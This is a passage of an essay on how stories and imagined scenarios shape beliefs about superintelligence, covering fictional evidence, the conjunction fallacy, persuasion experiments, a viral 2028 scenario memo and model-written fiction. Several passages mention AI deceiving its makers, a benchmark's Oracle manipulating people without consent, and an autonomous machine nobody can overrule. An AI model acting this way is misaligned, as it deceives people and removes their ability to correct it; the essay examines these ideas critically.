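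Banks thought the Culture's politics would come from living in space, not from its machines. He argued that ships and habitats in space can support themselves, so a government or company on a planet would struggle to control them, while the people aboard depend on each other to stay alive. He summed up the result as "socialism within, anarchy without". He treated artificial intelligence as a separate force in the Culture. On his account, a company that built a Mind on Earth would have no reason to expect a society like the Culture to follow.

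Hassabis came close to this problem in an interview with the journalist Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*. Asked how the wealth from AI would reach everyone, he said he had not spent much time on the question. He expected "radical abundance", in which almost free energy would make water, fuel and eventually asteroid mining cheap. Perrigo replied that somebody could still get rich from the asteroids, and that land is finite. Hassabis accepted that people would probably still want power and said the new conditions would probably need a new political philosophy. Banks had offered one in 1994, with referenda, no money and a rule for keeping power away from people who want it. Developers may well reject it because it relies on Minds respecting the votes of people they could easily overrule. They would then have to say what would make such a machine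 accept a vote, which neither Musk's tweet nor Hassabis's praise addresses.

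## What stories do to a reader's judgement

A reader can know that a machine is invented, as Banks's Minds are, and still reason from it as if somebody had observed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote the story of Sable, called this mistake generalisation from fictional evidence.

### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky (2007) begins *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* with a conversation he often had, in which he would bring up advanced AI and the other person would respond with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. Nobody in these conversations thought the stories were true, so the mistake takes some work to identify.

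Stories can mislead readers partly because writers pick events for their effect. Yudkowsky quotes a remark by Bostrom that films hardly ever show humanity going extinct suddenly and without warning. Such an ending may be much more probable than heroes driving off an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch. The writer also has to commit to one course of events, even where an analyst could answer "I don't know". Yudkowsky parodies a story that doesn't commit, in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent.

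Audiences remember a story's whole chain of events under a short label, such as "*The Matrix*", and it starts to feel like a single idea. When somebody later proposes building a very clever AI, a listener asks whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. To Yudkowsky, this sounds like asking whether it didn't lead to nuclear war on Alpha Centauri, as if the film were "an illustrative historical case" from somewhere else.

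A story can distort a reader's judgement even if the reader doesn't believe it. People who had seen the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's attack. Yudkowsky caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Somebody had cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in a Vinge novel, to argue that linking brains to computers would not make people much cleverer. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that Tunç did not exist.

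Probability theory explains why the film is such poor evidence. An observation E supports a hypothesis H only if E is more likely when H is true than when it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)

A successful film in which a superintelligence turns on its makers is weak evidence that a real one would, because film-makers like revolts in any case. Suppose screenwriters know a little about the subject, so that the probability of such a film is 0.90 if a real superintelligence would turn on its makers and 0.85 if it would not. A viewer who thought a real revolt 10 per cent likely before the film should think it about 10.5 per cent likely afterwards. A hundred more such films add little, because screenwriters copy one another.

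Yudkowsky also objects that people skip the step of working out which possibilities deserve attention, which should come before weighing the evidence for any of them. He measures the evidence this step takes in bits. Each bit halves the number of possibilities, so 20 bits pick out one from about a million. He supposes, for illustration, that a future as detailed as *The Matrix* takes 100 bits to specify. Someone who opens the discussion by asking whether AIs will put people in capsules would then need about 98 bits of evidence just to justify singling out that future. Those 98 bits would leave only four possibilities, and the hard work would be over. His complaint is close to Entman's point about frames, since people who start from *The Matrix* ask who would win the war instead of what other kinds of mind somebody might build.

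He is less convincing on psychology. His case for how much harm a two-hour film might do relies on research in which a glimpse of one word shifted people's judgements, but psychologists have since failed to reproduce some of the best-known results of this kind. He thinks the most damaging effect of other people's stories is that they stop readers from using their own imaginations. That can happen, but a reader who had never opened *Solaris* might not have thought of a mind humans can't understand. A story can reasonably give readers a new possibility to consider, even though it gives them almost no reason to think that possibility likely.

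### Why detail persuades

A story can also mislead a reader who never cites it as a case, because its details make the ending easier to believe. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, named the conjunction fallacy, which is to judge that two events together are more probable than one of them alone. This is always an error:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

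Every future that contains both events also contains each of them.

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. Both groups used a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent or more. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers, was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. Participants thus rated the longer story more than three times as likely as the shorter one, although it cannot be more likely because it includes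 the shorter one.

However, each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody in Istanbul contradicted himself. Perhaps reading about the invasion made one group think of a route to a diplomatic break that the other group had missed, in which case the low estimate was the mistake. That explanation does not fit another of Tversky and Kahneman's studies, in which people saw both statements. They told 115 students about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Fifty-eight per cent wrongly chose the second. When the age belonged to an unrelated Mr G., only 29 per cent made the corresponding error, so the link between age and heart attacks apparently accounted for much of the effect. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely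 an effect is once its cause has occurred, and that this higher figure raises their estimate for the pair.

Another of their tests closely resembles the destroyer story. Students ranked several suspicions about Mr P., a secretive businessman under police investigation. For some students, the list included the suspicion that he had killed an employee. For others, it said that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. Students who saw the motive ranked the killing as more likely, although the version without it covers murder for any reason. In this and similar problems, a motive had this effect if it explained the act, seemed fairly likely in itself and was not obvious. A novelist who wants readers to believe in a murderous machine looks for a motive with the same three qualities.

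The error grows with the length of the plot. Suppose a story about superintelligence needs ten things to happen, each has an 80 per cent chance, and they are independent, so that none affects the chance of another. Each one sounds like a fairly safe bet. The chance of all ten is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.107

or about 11 per cent. A reader who nods at every chapter may feel that the whole story is about as likely as its chapters.

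Each event in a well-made plot usually helps to bring about the next, so the events are not independent. If the first of ten events has an 80 per cent chance, and each of the others has a 95 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.8 × 0.95^9, or about 50 per cent. Critics who forget this can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, and noted that a 50 per cent chance at each would give Trump about a 2 per cent chance overall. Trump won the nomination. One surprise does not refute an estimate of 2 per cent, but a candidate who clears the early hurdles has become more likely to clear the later ones.

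Tversky and Kahneman also note that people who judge by scenarios tend to be biased towards expecting a plan to succeed, because success follows a single path while failure can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. If a machine's ten-step plan has an 11 per cent chance of working, the other 89 per cent is spread across breakdowns, leaks and accidents, few of which are dramatic enough for a film.

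### When one story stands for many

A defender may reply that the story is one example from a family of similar outcomes, and that readers should judge the probability of the whole family rather than of the exact sequence of events. The probabilities of mutually exclusive routes to the same ending add up, so forty routes with a 1 per cent chance each give that ending a 40 per cent chance. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this reply when they stand by Sable's victory but not by the particular moves that lead to it.

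The reply works if the author can say what the members of the family have in common and show that the ending survives changes to the details. A reader can test this by changing one event at a time. A strong chess player who can't use one opening will win with another. The total victory of Williamson's humanoids, by contrast, depends on a central machine that nobody can reach, so the novel represents only futures in which such a machine exists. Routes may also share a weak step. If all forty routes require the machine to hide its intentions from its makers, one good way of detecting this could block them all.

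An author can also abuse the reply by using the vivid scenario to persuade people, then claiming to defend only the family of similar scenarios when a critic refutes one of its steps. The story cannot supply the separate argument that the family needs. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability, but they called it highly misleading to use them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

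### Experiments on readers and users

The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock provided the standard evidence that stories change beliefs in "The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives" (2000). They devised a questionnaire to measure narrative transportation, the absorption of a reader's attention, feelings and mental images in a story. They then ran four experiments, with 97, 69, 274 and 258 participants. In one of their texts, "Murder at the Mall", a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre.

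Green and Brock found that the more absorbed readers were in a story, the more their beliefs agreed with it, for instance about restricting the freedom of psychiatric patients. Absorbed readers also found fewer passages that rang false. Labelling the story as fact or fiction made little difference. People who already agree with a story may find it more absorbing, so in the last experiment Green and Brock gave some participants reading instructions that reduced their absorption. Those readers' beliefs agreed less with the story, which suggests that absorption helps change beliefs.

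Stories usually have a modest effect on what people believe. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard pooled studies of this effect in 2016 and found a correlation of about 0.17 between reading or watching a narrative and holding the beliefs it favours.

"Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?" (2018), by the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, reports a survey experiment on Americans' views of fully autonomous weapons, often called killer robots. Respondents who had watched more films with frightening armed AI were more opposed to the weapons. Young and Carpenter reminded some respondents of popular culture before asking for their views, and among heavy viewers the reminder strengthened this association. Respondents had chosen their own films, so the association does not show that the films caused the opposition. The effect of the reminder is better evidence of the films'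 influence, and it suggests that a film seen earlier can begin to affect a viewer's judgement when somebody mentions it.

Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested how people's beliefs about a chatbot affect their experience of it. They told each of 310 participants that an AI companion for mental health had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. The description did not depend on the program, since some people in each group talked to a version built on the language model GPT-3 and others to a simple program modelled on ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. In the group told to expect caring motives, 88 per cent afterwards believed in them, while only 44 per cent of those warned about manipulation believed the warning. People who expected care rated the companion as more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. With GPT-3, the tone of the conversations also drifted towards what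 users had expected, since a language model tends to reply warmly to warm messages. These results from a short description and a chat with a companion may not carry over to novels, or to judgements about what a far more capable system would do.

An older experiment is closer to how people use imagined futures. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine watching either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford win on election night. They then tended to think the candidate they had pictured was more likely to win, although they had learned nothing new about him.

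The most relevant recent work used headlines instead of stories. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total and found that headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe. Headlines make claims about the real world, so readers have some reason to revise their beliefs after reading them.

None of these experiments tested a story about superintelligence. Such a story could have a larger effect than "Murder at the Mall", because readers can check that story against their memories of real shopping centres but have no memories of a superintelligence. The effect could also be smaller if readers dismiss the whole subject as entertainment. A direct test would give one group a story, another an essay with the same argument and a third neither, then ask everyone to estimate probabilities that day and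 again a month later.

### A memo from June 2028

Something similar happened on the stock market in February 2026, though without a control group. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and the investor Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on a Sunday. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes it as financial fiction in the form of a "macro memo from June 2028". In the memo, companies replace programmers, financial advisers and middle managers with AI agents, spend the savings on more AI and then lay off more people. Former high earners stop spending and default on their mortgages. Unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by 38 per cent.

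OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* reproduces a preface in which the writers call the text "a scenario, not a prediction", but the rest of the text looks like ordinary research. flyingpenguin's *Citrini AI Bear Porn is a Lesson in Helplessness*, a hostile blog post, points to the ticker symbols, percentages to two decimal places and real company names, and argues that such a format persuades people despite the disclaimer. Green and Brock's result about labels gives this some support, although their readers had no money at stake.

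The next day the S&P 500 fell 1 per cent and the Dow Jones 1.7 per cent. DoorDash, a food-delivery company that features prominently in the memo, lost 6.6 per cent, and IBM lost 13 per cent in its worst day since 2000, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay Zeka'nın geleceği raporu, finans devlerinin hisselerini vurdu*. Shah admitted he had expected a small reaction. DePorre (2026), in *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*, called the memo the primary reason for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that this may have been the first AI-related dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

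Investors had other reasons to sell that Monday. The previous Friday, the Supreme Court had ruled against President Trump's tariffs. He responded with a temporary 10 per cent tariff, which he raised to 15 per cent on Saturday (CommBank, *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact*, 2026). Reuters' *Wall Street ends sharply lower amid AI displacement fears* attributed the losses to both the ruling and worries about AI. Horner (2026), in *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns*, linked the falls in IBM and Microsoft to new programming features that Anthropic had announced for Claude Code.

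Investors were already worried about AI before the memo appeared. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 dropped 1.6 per cent on 12 February, ten days before the memo, as investors sold shares in companies that AI might hurt. That was a bigger fall than the one after the memo. Financial Express' *Who is Alap Shah?* reports that a fund of software shares lost 4.8 per cent on the Monday after the memo, bringing its decline since September to about 35 per cent. The fund must therefore have been down about 32 per cent before most investors had heard of Citrini's June 2028.

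The fall in DoorDash's shares is better evidence that the memo had some effect, since neither tariffs nor a programming tool obviously explains a sharp drop in a food-delivery company. But the memo also contained an argument. Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, quotes a passage in which cheap AI programming lets dozens of rivals launch delivery apps and lure drivers away. An investor could find the same argument convincing in a plain analyst's note. Another might sell without believing it, because she expects others to sell. Even if the memo caused part of the fall, nobody can tell how much of that effect was due to its being a story.

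Krugman thinks the memo may have played a role, although it contained no news, because investors were already on edge. He compares it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which he says sent thousands of Americans into a panic. The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow have argued that newspapers hugely exaggerated that panic. People enjoy hearing that a story had great power over its audience, which is a reason to be careful with Krugman's claim about the memo too.

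The reporting contains a small example of fictional evidence. Horner wrote that Citrini had "indicated" AI advances could lead to 10 per cent unemployment. The figure was part of the memo's plot, but in a market report it sounds like a finding.

Economists meanwhile tested the plot step by step. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen by 11 per cent in a year, as Lichtenberg reports. He also argued that replacing office workers on the memo's scale would take so much computing power that its price would rise, leaving people cheaper for some tasks. Citadel's main objection was that the crash would happen only if the people who profit from AI spent almost none of the money. Krugman similarly argued that lower prices would leave other customers with more to spend. He allowed an exception if the losers were deeply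 in debt, but saw no evidence that they were.

Treating the memo's scenario as one of a family of outcomes does not answer these objections. Citrini could have replaced DoorDash with any other middleman, but every version that ends in this kind of crash requires total spending to collapse. A milder scenario may still be plausible. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky suggested a comparison with early industrial Britain, where output grew while wages stagnated. That outcome would call for different remedies than a crash would.

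### Habits for readers and writers

A writer can state the premise in one sentence before the story begins, and a reader can try to do so afterwards. A writer who cannot do this may have only a mood in mind. The premise of the Citrini memo might be "AI agents become cheap enough to replace most office workers". Stating it makes it easier to notice assumptions that do not follow from it, such as that owners never spend their profits.

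Writing rival endings from the same starting point makes a single imagined outcome less persuasive. Carroll's result is one reason to try this. In 1995, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman also found that people who explained how things might turn out differently became less attached to the outcome they had explained first. *AI 2027* has two endings, but a writer who only adds a happy ending to an unhappy one may just put the saviour beside the destroyer. At least one ending should change something else, such as the number of machines or who can overrule them. The rival also needs as much detail as the original, or readers will prefer the original because it is better written.

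Probabilities are better stated outside the story. If a fictional scientist puts the chance of a disaster at 5 per cent just before it happens, readers will remember that she was wrong to be calm, even though the author chose the outcome. An author who has a real estimate can publish it separately, with a date and a definition that other people can check. Shah came near to this when he predicted, outside the memo, that AI could reduce white-collar employment by 5 per cent within 18 months. Anyone can compare that figure with employment data in August 2027, although he said only that the fall "could" happen.

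Readers who want to estimate how likely a story is will do better to count cases than to judge how convincing it feels. Tversky and Kahneman found that people commit the conjunction fallacy much less often when they think in numbers of cases. A reader can imagine 100 futures that begin like the story and estimate in how many the machine deceives its makers. She can then estimate in how many of those it also escapes, a number that cannot be larger than the first.

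## Writing futures of superintelligence with language models

In an afternoon, a language model can write 100 futures for a researcher to count, more than few people could write themselves. In *Re-Envisioning Superintelligence using Generative AI and Science Fiction* (2025), a paper for the First International Superintelligence Conference, Soumya Banerjee of the University of Cambridge used such models and some older science fiction to look for a different concept of superintelligence.

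In the abstract, Banerjee criticises the prevailing stories about superintelligence for swinging between "boundless techno-optimism" and "apocalyptic dystopia". Banerjee proposes a superintelligence that develops together with people instead of competing with them, and bases this idea on collective symbiosis, ethical autonomy and creative play. Banerjee draws on *Solaris*, *The Cyberiad*, *The Humanoids*, *Singularity Sky* and *Permutation City*.

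The abstract does not define the three terms, but each seems to challenge an assumption of the usual stories. In biology, symbiosis means different organisms living closely together, so a symbiotic machine would not stay apart from people. Play need not aim at any result, so a playful machine might have no goal anyone could name. Ethical autonomy presumably means the machine acts on its own moral judgement, since Banerjee rejects both "rigid safety constraints" and "benevolent paternalism".

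Ethical autonomy is the riskiest of the three. Williamson's humanoids also act on principle, and people suffer because nobody can overrule them. The humanoids follow a fixed rule, whereas Banerjee's machine would keep changing along with the people around it. Those people would still need a way to object and some reason to expect the machine to listen. Symbiosis doesn't guarantee that people would benefit either, because many biologists count parasitism as a form of it.

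### From a folder of books to a draft

Banerjee (2025), in *science_fiction_LLM*, a public code repository, lists the procedures that go with the paper. The main one is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches passages from a chosen library and gives them to a language model along with the request. It usually works like this:

1. The program cuts the documents into passages, often a few hundred words long.
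2. A second model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists.
3. The program turns the request into numbers in the same way and looks for the passages whose numbers are most like it.
4. It pastes the best few passages into the prompt, and the language model writes an answer.

A common measure of likeness for two lists a and b is

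similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for their size. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. The language model uses the passages from the library for this one answer, but they don't permanently change it.

Banerjee's repository also has logs of what the models wrote and files of system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The library is a folder named "papers". The model works from Lem's own sentences only if that folder holds the novels rather than scholarship about them.

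An invented example, which uses nothing from Banerjee's files, shows how the parts fit together. A writer called Ines has a folder with two short stories. In "The Ferry", a harbour computer learns the currents from an old ferryman. In "The Siege", a computer starves a city into surrender. Ines asks for a superintelligence that is a partner to people.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, one for cooperation and one for danger. (Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands, and few of them have such a clear meaning.) The request gets (4, 1), a passage from "The Ferry" gets (3, 1), and a passage from "The Siege" gets (1, 4). The ferry passage scores 13 / (√17 × √10), or about 0.997, and the siege passage scores 8 / 17, or about 0.47. Ines has told the program to fetch one passage, so it fetches the one from "The Ferry".

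| Stage | What happens in the invented example | What Ines decided |
|---|---|---|
| Library | Two stories go into the folder | Which stories to include, and which to leave out |
| Request | "Re-imagine superintelligence as a partner to people" | The word "partner" |
| Retrieved passage | "The harbour computer knew the tides. It asked the ferryman which boats carried the sick." | How long the passages are, and how many to fetch |
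| Prompt | A standing instruction to avoid villains, then the passage, then the request | Every word of the instruction |
| Draft | "Nobody in the valley could say which half of the harvest plan was the machine's." | To keep this draft and delete one in which the machine leaves |

Ines made a choice at every stage. The retrieval stage is the easiest to overlook, because the program seems to consult the whole library. "The Siege" was in the folder, but the program never passed it to the model. Similarly, a search for harmonious machines could retrieve the promise to serve mankind from *The Humanoids* but miss the chapters about its consequences. Adding gloomier books to the folder would not necessarily help.

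Banerjee's repository also contains a simple agent, in this case a program that repeatedly asks one of OpenAI's models to re-envision AI. If each request starts afresh, repetition is a good way to find rare ideas. An idea with a 2 per cent chance of appearing in any one answer has a 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent, chance of appearing at least once in 100 answers. Someone still has to pick it out from the others. If the program instead feeds each answer into the next request, the answers may drift far from the original topic or keep repeating the same phrase. Either way, the same model wrote all the answers, so they are not independent opinions.

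The last procedure uses a research agent, which typically divides a question into smaller ones, searches for material, reads it and writes a report. The agent could find a book that Banerjee had not thought of, which would make the result depend less on the original choice of books. But it would also start from the request and tend to search for what the request mentions.

### Who thought of the symbiosis?

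If someone chooses books about unusual machines and asks a model to reimagine superintelligence, and the model describes an unusual machine, the idea could have come from the books, the request, the model or the person who chose among the drafts.

The books can explain part of the proposal. *The Cyberiad* is playful, *Permutation City* blurs the line between people and programs, and *The Humanoids* is a warning against the paternalism that Banerjee rejects. But they are odd sources for a machine that develops together with humanity. The scientists in *Solaris* never establish what the ocean wants, and the Eschaton mostly keeps away from people, so something else probably contributed to it.

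One candidate is the text that models learn from, because human-machine symbiosis is an old idea. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider published "Man-Computer Symbiosis" in 1960. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* appeared in April 2025, the month Banerjee created the repository. It proposes that people and superintelligence adapt their values to each other, and lists principles for both, such as mutual trust and respect for different kinds of intelligence. The paper belongs to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, and does not base its argument on novels. Weyl likewise described superintelligence as collective in the talk the Harvard Gazette reported.

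Models may also lean towards cooperation because developers train them to be agreeable. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) pairs decisions by fictional machines with alternatives. In one case, an Oracle that has become superintelligent decides to manipulate people through their communication channels without their consent. The alternatives include asking its creators to clarify their conflicting instructions, consulting ethicists and testing its plan on a small scale first. Most of these are what one would expect from a polite assistant, but they would not work in a thriller.

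People who have written with models attribute more of the result to the prompt and the source material. Catherine Clarke and Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London and Google DeepMind, gave a chatbot the beginning of a story and tried prompts of varying detail. Crude prompts produced flat stories and refined ones produced more literary prose, according to Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, which concluded that "what we give to a generative AI is returned to us". In *novel distillation notes* (2026), a blogger describes giving a model his own posts and nearly two days of recorded conversation. He thinks simply asking for science fiction would have been very unlikely to produce anything as deep. He may be right, but the story may also seem deep to him because it was made from his own conversations.

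Symbiosis could still be a good idea. Human novelists also rework what they have read, and readers can judge an idea without knowing where it came from. But Banerjee also makes a claim about method, that generative AI and science fiction enable people to reimagine superintelligence. The novels were not needed for this if the same model gives the same answer without them.

This is easier to test with a program than with a novelist, because an author who has read *Solaris* cannot write the same book again without having read it. Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, points out that experiments on people are hard to run and proposes using models for simulations, eventually including literary histories that never happened. Banerjee's question needs only a much smaller experiment. The experimenter could give the same model either the five books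 or five others of similar age and quality, and ask it either to re-envision superintelligence or simply to describe it, testing all four combinations. Raters who do not know which combination produced each draft would then mark the drafts in which people and machines develop together.

Here are two invented sets of results, as percentages of drafts.

| Library and request | If the request does most of the work | If the books do most of the work |
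|---|---|---|
| The five books, "re-envision" | 80 | 80 |
| Five other books, "re-envision" | 78 | 35 |
| The five books, "describe" | 30 | 70 |
| Five other books, "describe" | 28 | 25 |

In the middle column, changing the books shifts the result by 2 percentage points on average, and changing the request shifts it by 50. In the right-hand column, changing the books shifts it by 45 points and changing the request by 10. A project that runs only its own books with its own request produces only the top row, which is the same in both columns.

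In such a test, an editor would have to remove names such as Harey from the drafts, or the raters would guess which library was used. People should do at least some of the rating, because a model may favour prose like its own. A fifth condition with no library would show what the model writes without one. The experimenter should also keep every draft, since choosing the most interesting ones would bring back the preference the test is meant to exclude.

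### Stories that help people think of harms

Other researchers have used language models to write about more ordinary futures, where readers can check more of the output. In 2023 Zana Buçinca and colleagues presented AHA! (Anticipating Harms of AI). They combined ways a proposed system might misbehave with the people this might affect, and wrote short vignettes that left the harm blank. Crowd workers and a language model completed the vignettes, and together they described a wider range of harms than either did alone.

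In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) worried that people may stop thinking about harms if software lists them. So they had language models write the stories and left people to identify the harms themselves.

They collected 38 ideas for consumer health products from *Wired* articles, company descriptions and medical papers, including an app that estimates heart rate with a phone camera. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned the ideas into use cases that specified what the system does, who uses it and on whom, the setting, the expected benefit, a potential harm and a way for things to go wrong. A model then simulated each case by writing all the characters' thoughts, actions and speech. After each action, a "world agent" generated the response of the surroundings. In one scene, a Dr Patel opens a screen during a therapy session,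 and the world agent supplies a stress score of 7.3 out of 10 and a warning that the patient may be masking emotion in a "Southeast Asian expression style". Finally, a model condensed the record of the scene into a five-sentence story.

Zhao and colleagues compared these stories with others that GPT-4o had planned and written in a single step. GPT-4o also judged the comparisons. Stories by Google's Gemma model won 91 per cent of them when Gemma used the acted-out method and 73 per cent when it used the simpler one. Because GPT-4o was judging rivals to its own work, the judgements of two graduate students are a useful check. They preferred the acted-out method in 76 per cent of cases with Gemma and 88 per cent with Meta's Llama 3. Removing the world agent's part lowered Gemma's win rate from 91 to 73 per cent, while removing the role-playing lowered it only to 85. Working out what the surroundings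 would do apparently improved the stories more than role-playing the characters did, which fits Finn's view that a story is useful because its author has to settle practical details.

They then asked people to think of harms. Among participants who had not read the stories, 79.1 per cent of the responses concerned privacy or well-being. Those who had read them spread their responses more evenly over all 17 types of harm. A perfectly even spread would have put about 12 per cent of responses in any two types.

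This evidence is better than the evidence in Banerjee's abstract, because there is a comparison group and the outcome is a count. It has a similar weakness, because GPT-4o had written a potential harm into every use case before the storytelling began, so readers may have been identifying harms that the model had already supplied. That might still help a design team, but the team would not know whether it needed stories, because a plain list of the same harms might have broadened people's answers just as much. Broader answers also aren't necessarily more accurate, since a participant who names all 17 types may include several that will never occur. In healthcare, at least, the team can check its list with people at a clinic.

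### One attempt for each model

The Frontier Fiction Archive's *How the Archive Works* sets out rules for a collection of stories by leading AI models. Each model receives the same packet of material about the project and gets one official attempt. The editors save the raw output along with the settings, the version of the packet, any translation and their own decision. They choose the artwork and may reject a story, but say they do not coach models towards better stories or rewrite their output.

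These rules address some of the problems in Ines's workflow. An editor who asks for 50 stories and prints one makes a large contribution that readers can't see, and allowing only one attempt prevents this. Saving the packet also lets an outsider check what the model was given. The archive also reports some failures. It presents an OpenAI text as an "interrupted artifact" and leaves xAI's Grok out of the main list because two completed attempts fell short. Those two attempts seem to conflict with the one-attempt rule, but readers know about them only because the archive disclosed them.

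In the first set of stories, machines are part of institutions where people work, and there are no robot armies. In *The Custodian of Small Hours*, a Claude Opus 4.7 story in the Frontier Fiction Archive, a machine keeps dying people company at night. Another story is set in a city where human pain has become valuable data, until the system built to preserve life refuses to take part in the market. Three others follow a worker who certifies wills while dealing with extracted memories, an archivist who shelters records due for deletion, and a memory refinery worker who finds a fragment that cannot be smoothed out. These stories offer an alternative to the machine as saviour or destroyer, and they raise Finn's questions about who owns the system and what happens when it fails.

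Three stories about preserving memory are a lot for such a short list. The models may tend to write about the subject, and researchers have measured how similar machine-written stories are. The packet could also have prompted the theme. The Frontier Fiction Archive's introduction describes the stories as what the models made when given a literary tradition, a future they may help to build and "one official chance to be remembered". If the packet used similar words, they would have strongly suggested the theme. The archive could test this by giving the same models a second packet that does not mention being remembered.

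In *The language of the digital air*, Colella argues that publishers of AI literature surround it with unusually long explanations, which present the familiar figure of the author as a clever prompter. The archive's editors try to keep that figure out, but they wrote the packet. They sensibly call the stories artifacts, not predictions, but they also make the much stronger claim that the models are writing the futures "they think come next". To accept that, a reader would have to treat the stories as statements of what the models believe.

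### A story about AI and grief

On 11 March 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted a story of about 1,200 words by an unreleased model. The prompt, as The Drift's *Close reading ChatGPT's "metafiction"* gives it, was "Please write a metafictional literary short story about AI and grief." Metafiction is fiction that draws attention to being fiction. The narrator is a chatbot, and a woman called Mila, who has lost someone called Kai, keeps asking it what he might have said, according to The Hoya's *The Singularity Creative Writing Model Attempts Metafictional Literature*. Altman wrote that the model "got the vibe of metafiction so right", as quoted by Zvi, in *They Took MY Job?*

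*The Guardian* published the story the next day as "A Machine-Shaped Hand" and linked to a response by the British novelist Jeanette Winterson. In *OpenAI's short story is beautiful*, Winterson (2025) proposed reading AI as "alternative intelligence". She found the word "artificial" old-fashioned because most things, such as processed food and online dating, are already artificial. She argued that machines cannot feel, but that people can teach them "what feeling feels like". Ingram, in *Can OpenAI do creative writing?*, quotes Winterson's praise for the story's "understanding of its lack of understanding".

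Winterson's phrase replaces "artificial" with "alternative". People judge an artificial mind, like artificial flowers, by how closely it resembles the real thing, but they might ask what an alternative mind notices that they miss. Counter Craft's *MFA vs. LLM* complains that Winterson hardly discusses the story and seems to love "the idea of loving an AI story", and the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Literature Is Not a Vibe* also finds her case for its literary value unconvincing. These criticisms weaken her review more than her proposal, since AI could be a useful alternative to human thought even if this story is poor.

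The story is a strange example for Winterson to choose, however, because she values AI for being other, while Altman admired the story for getting a human genre right, which is evidence of likeness. The reflection on its limits that she praises is also close to what the prompt specified, since a metafictional story about AI almost has to include a machine that comments on being a machine.

In a BBC interview published in Portuguese by Correio Braziliense as *A escritora que desafia o pessimismo sobre o futuro da inteligência artificial* (2026), she read *Frankenstein* as a novel about an artificial form of life that somebody should have named, educated and introduced to the world. She thinks this goes well beyond aligning a machine with human values. According to the report, she also believes that AI is only a tool. People do not usually educate a tool or introduce it to the world, so she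 would need to choose between these views or explain how both can be true.

### Whether a model's story is testimony

Writers imagined machine authors long before they could read work by one. Gwern's *‘fiction by AI’ tag*, an index of the subject, includes Roald Dahl's "The Great Automatic Grammatizator" (1953), about a machine that produces saleable magazine stories. In *Imaginary Magnitude* (1973), Lem wrote the introduction to a non-existent scholarly history of "bitic literature", his name for works without a human author. One of his machines writes the novel that seems to be missing from Dostoevsky's career, and later ones produce work that humans can no longer follow. *50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know* (Liu, 2026) opens with an obituary for WHEEP-3, an AI famous for its criticism of other AIs.

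Lem's scholars study machine writing partly to learn about machines, and a reader of OpenAI's story may hope to do the same, since a language model seems well placed to know what it is like to be one. But the story isn't testimony. People accept testimony as evidence when a speaker tells them something as true and was in a position to know it, and fiction isn't told as true, whoever writes it. Readers don't take *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as Orwell's account of working at a ministry, for example. The case is harder when a model talks about itself in what seems to be its own voice.

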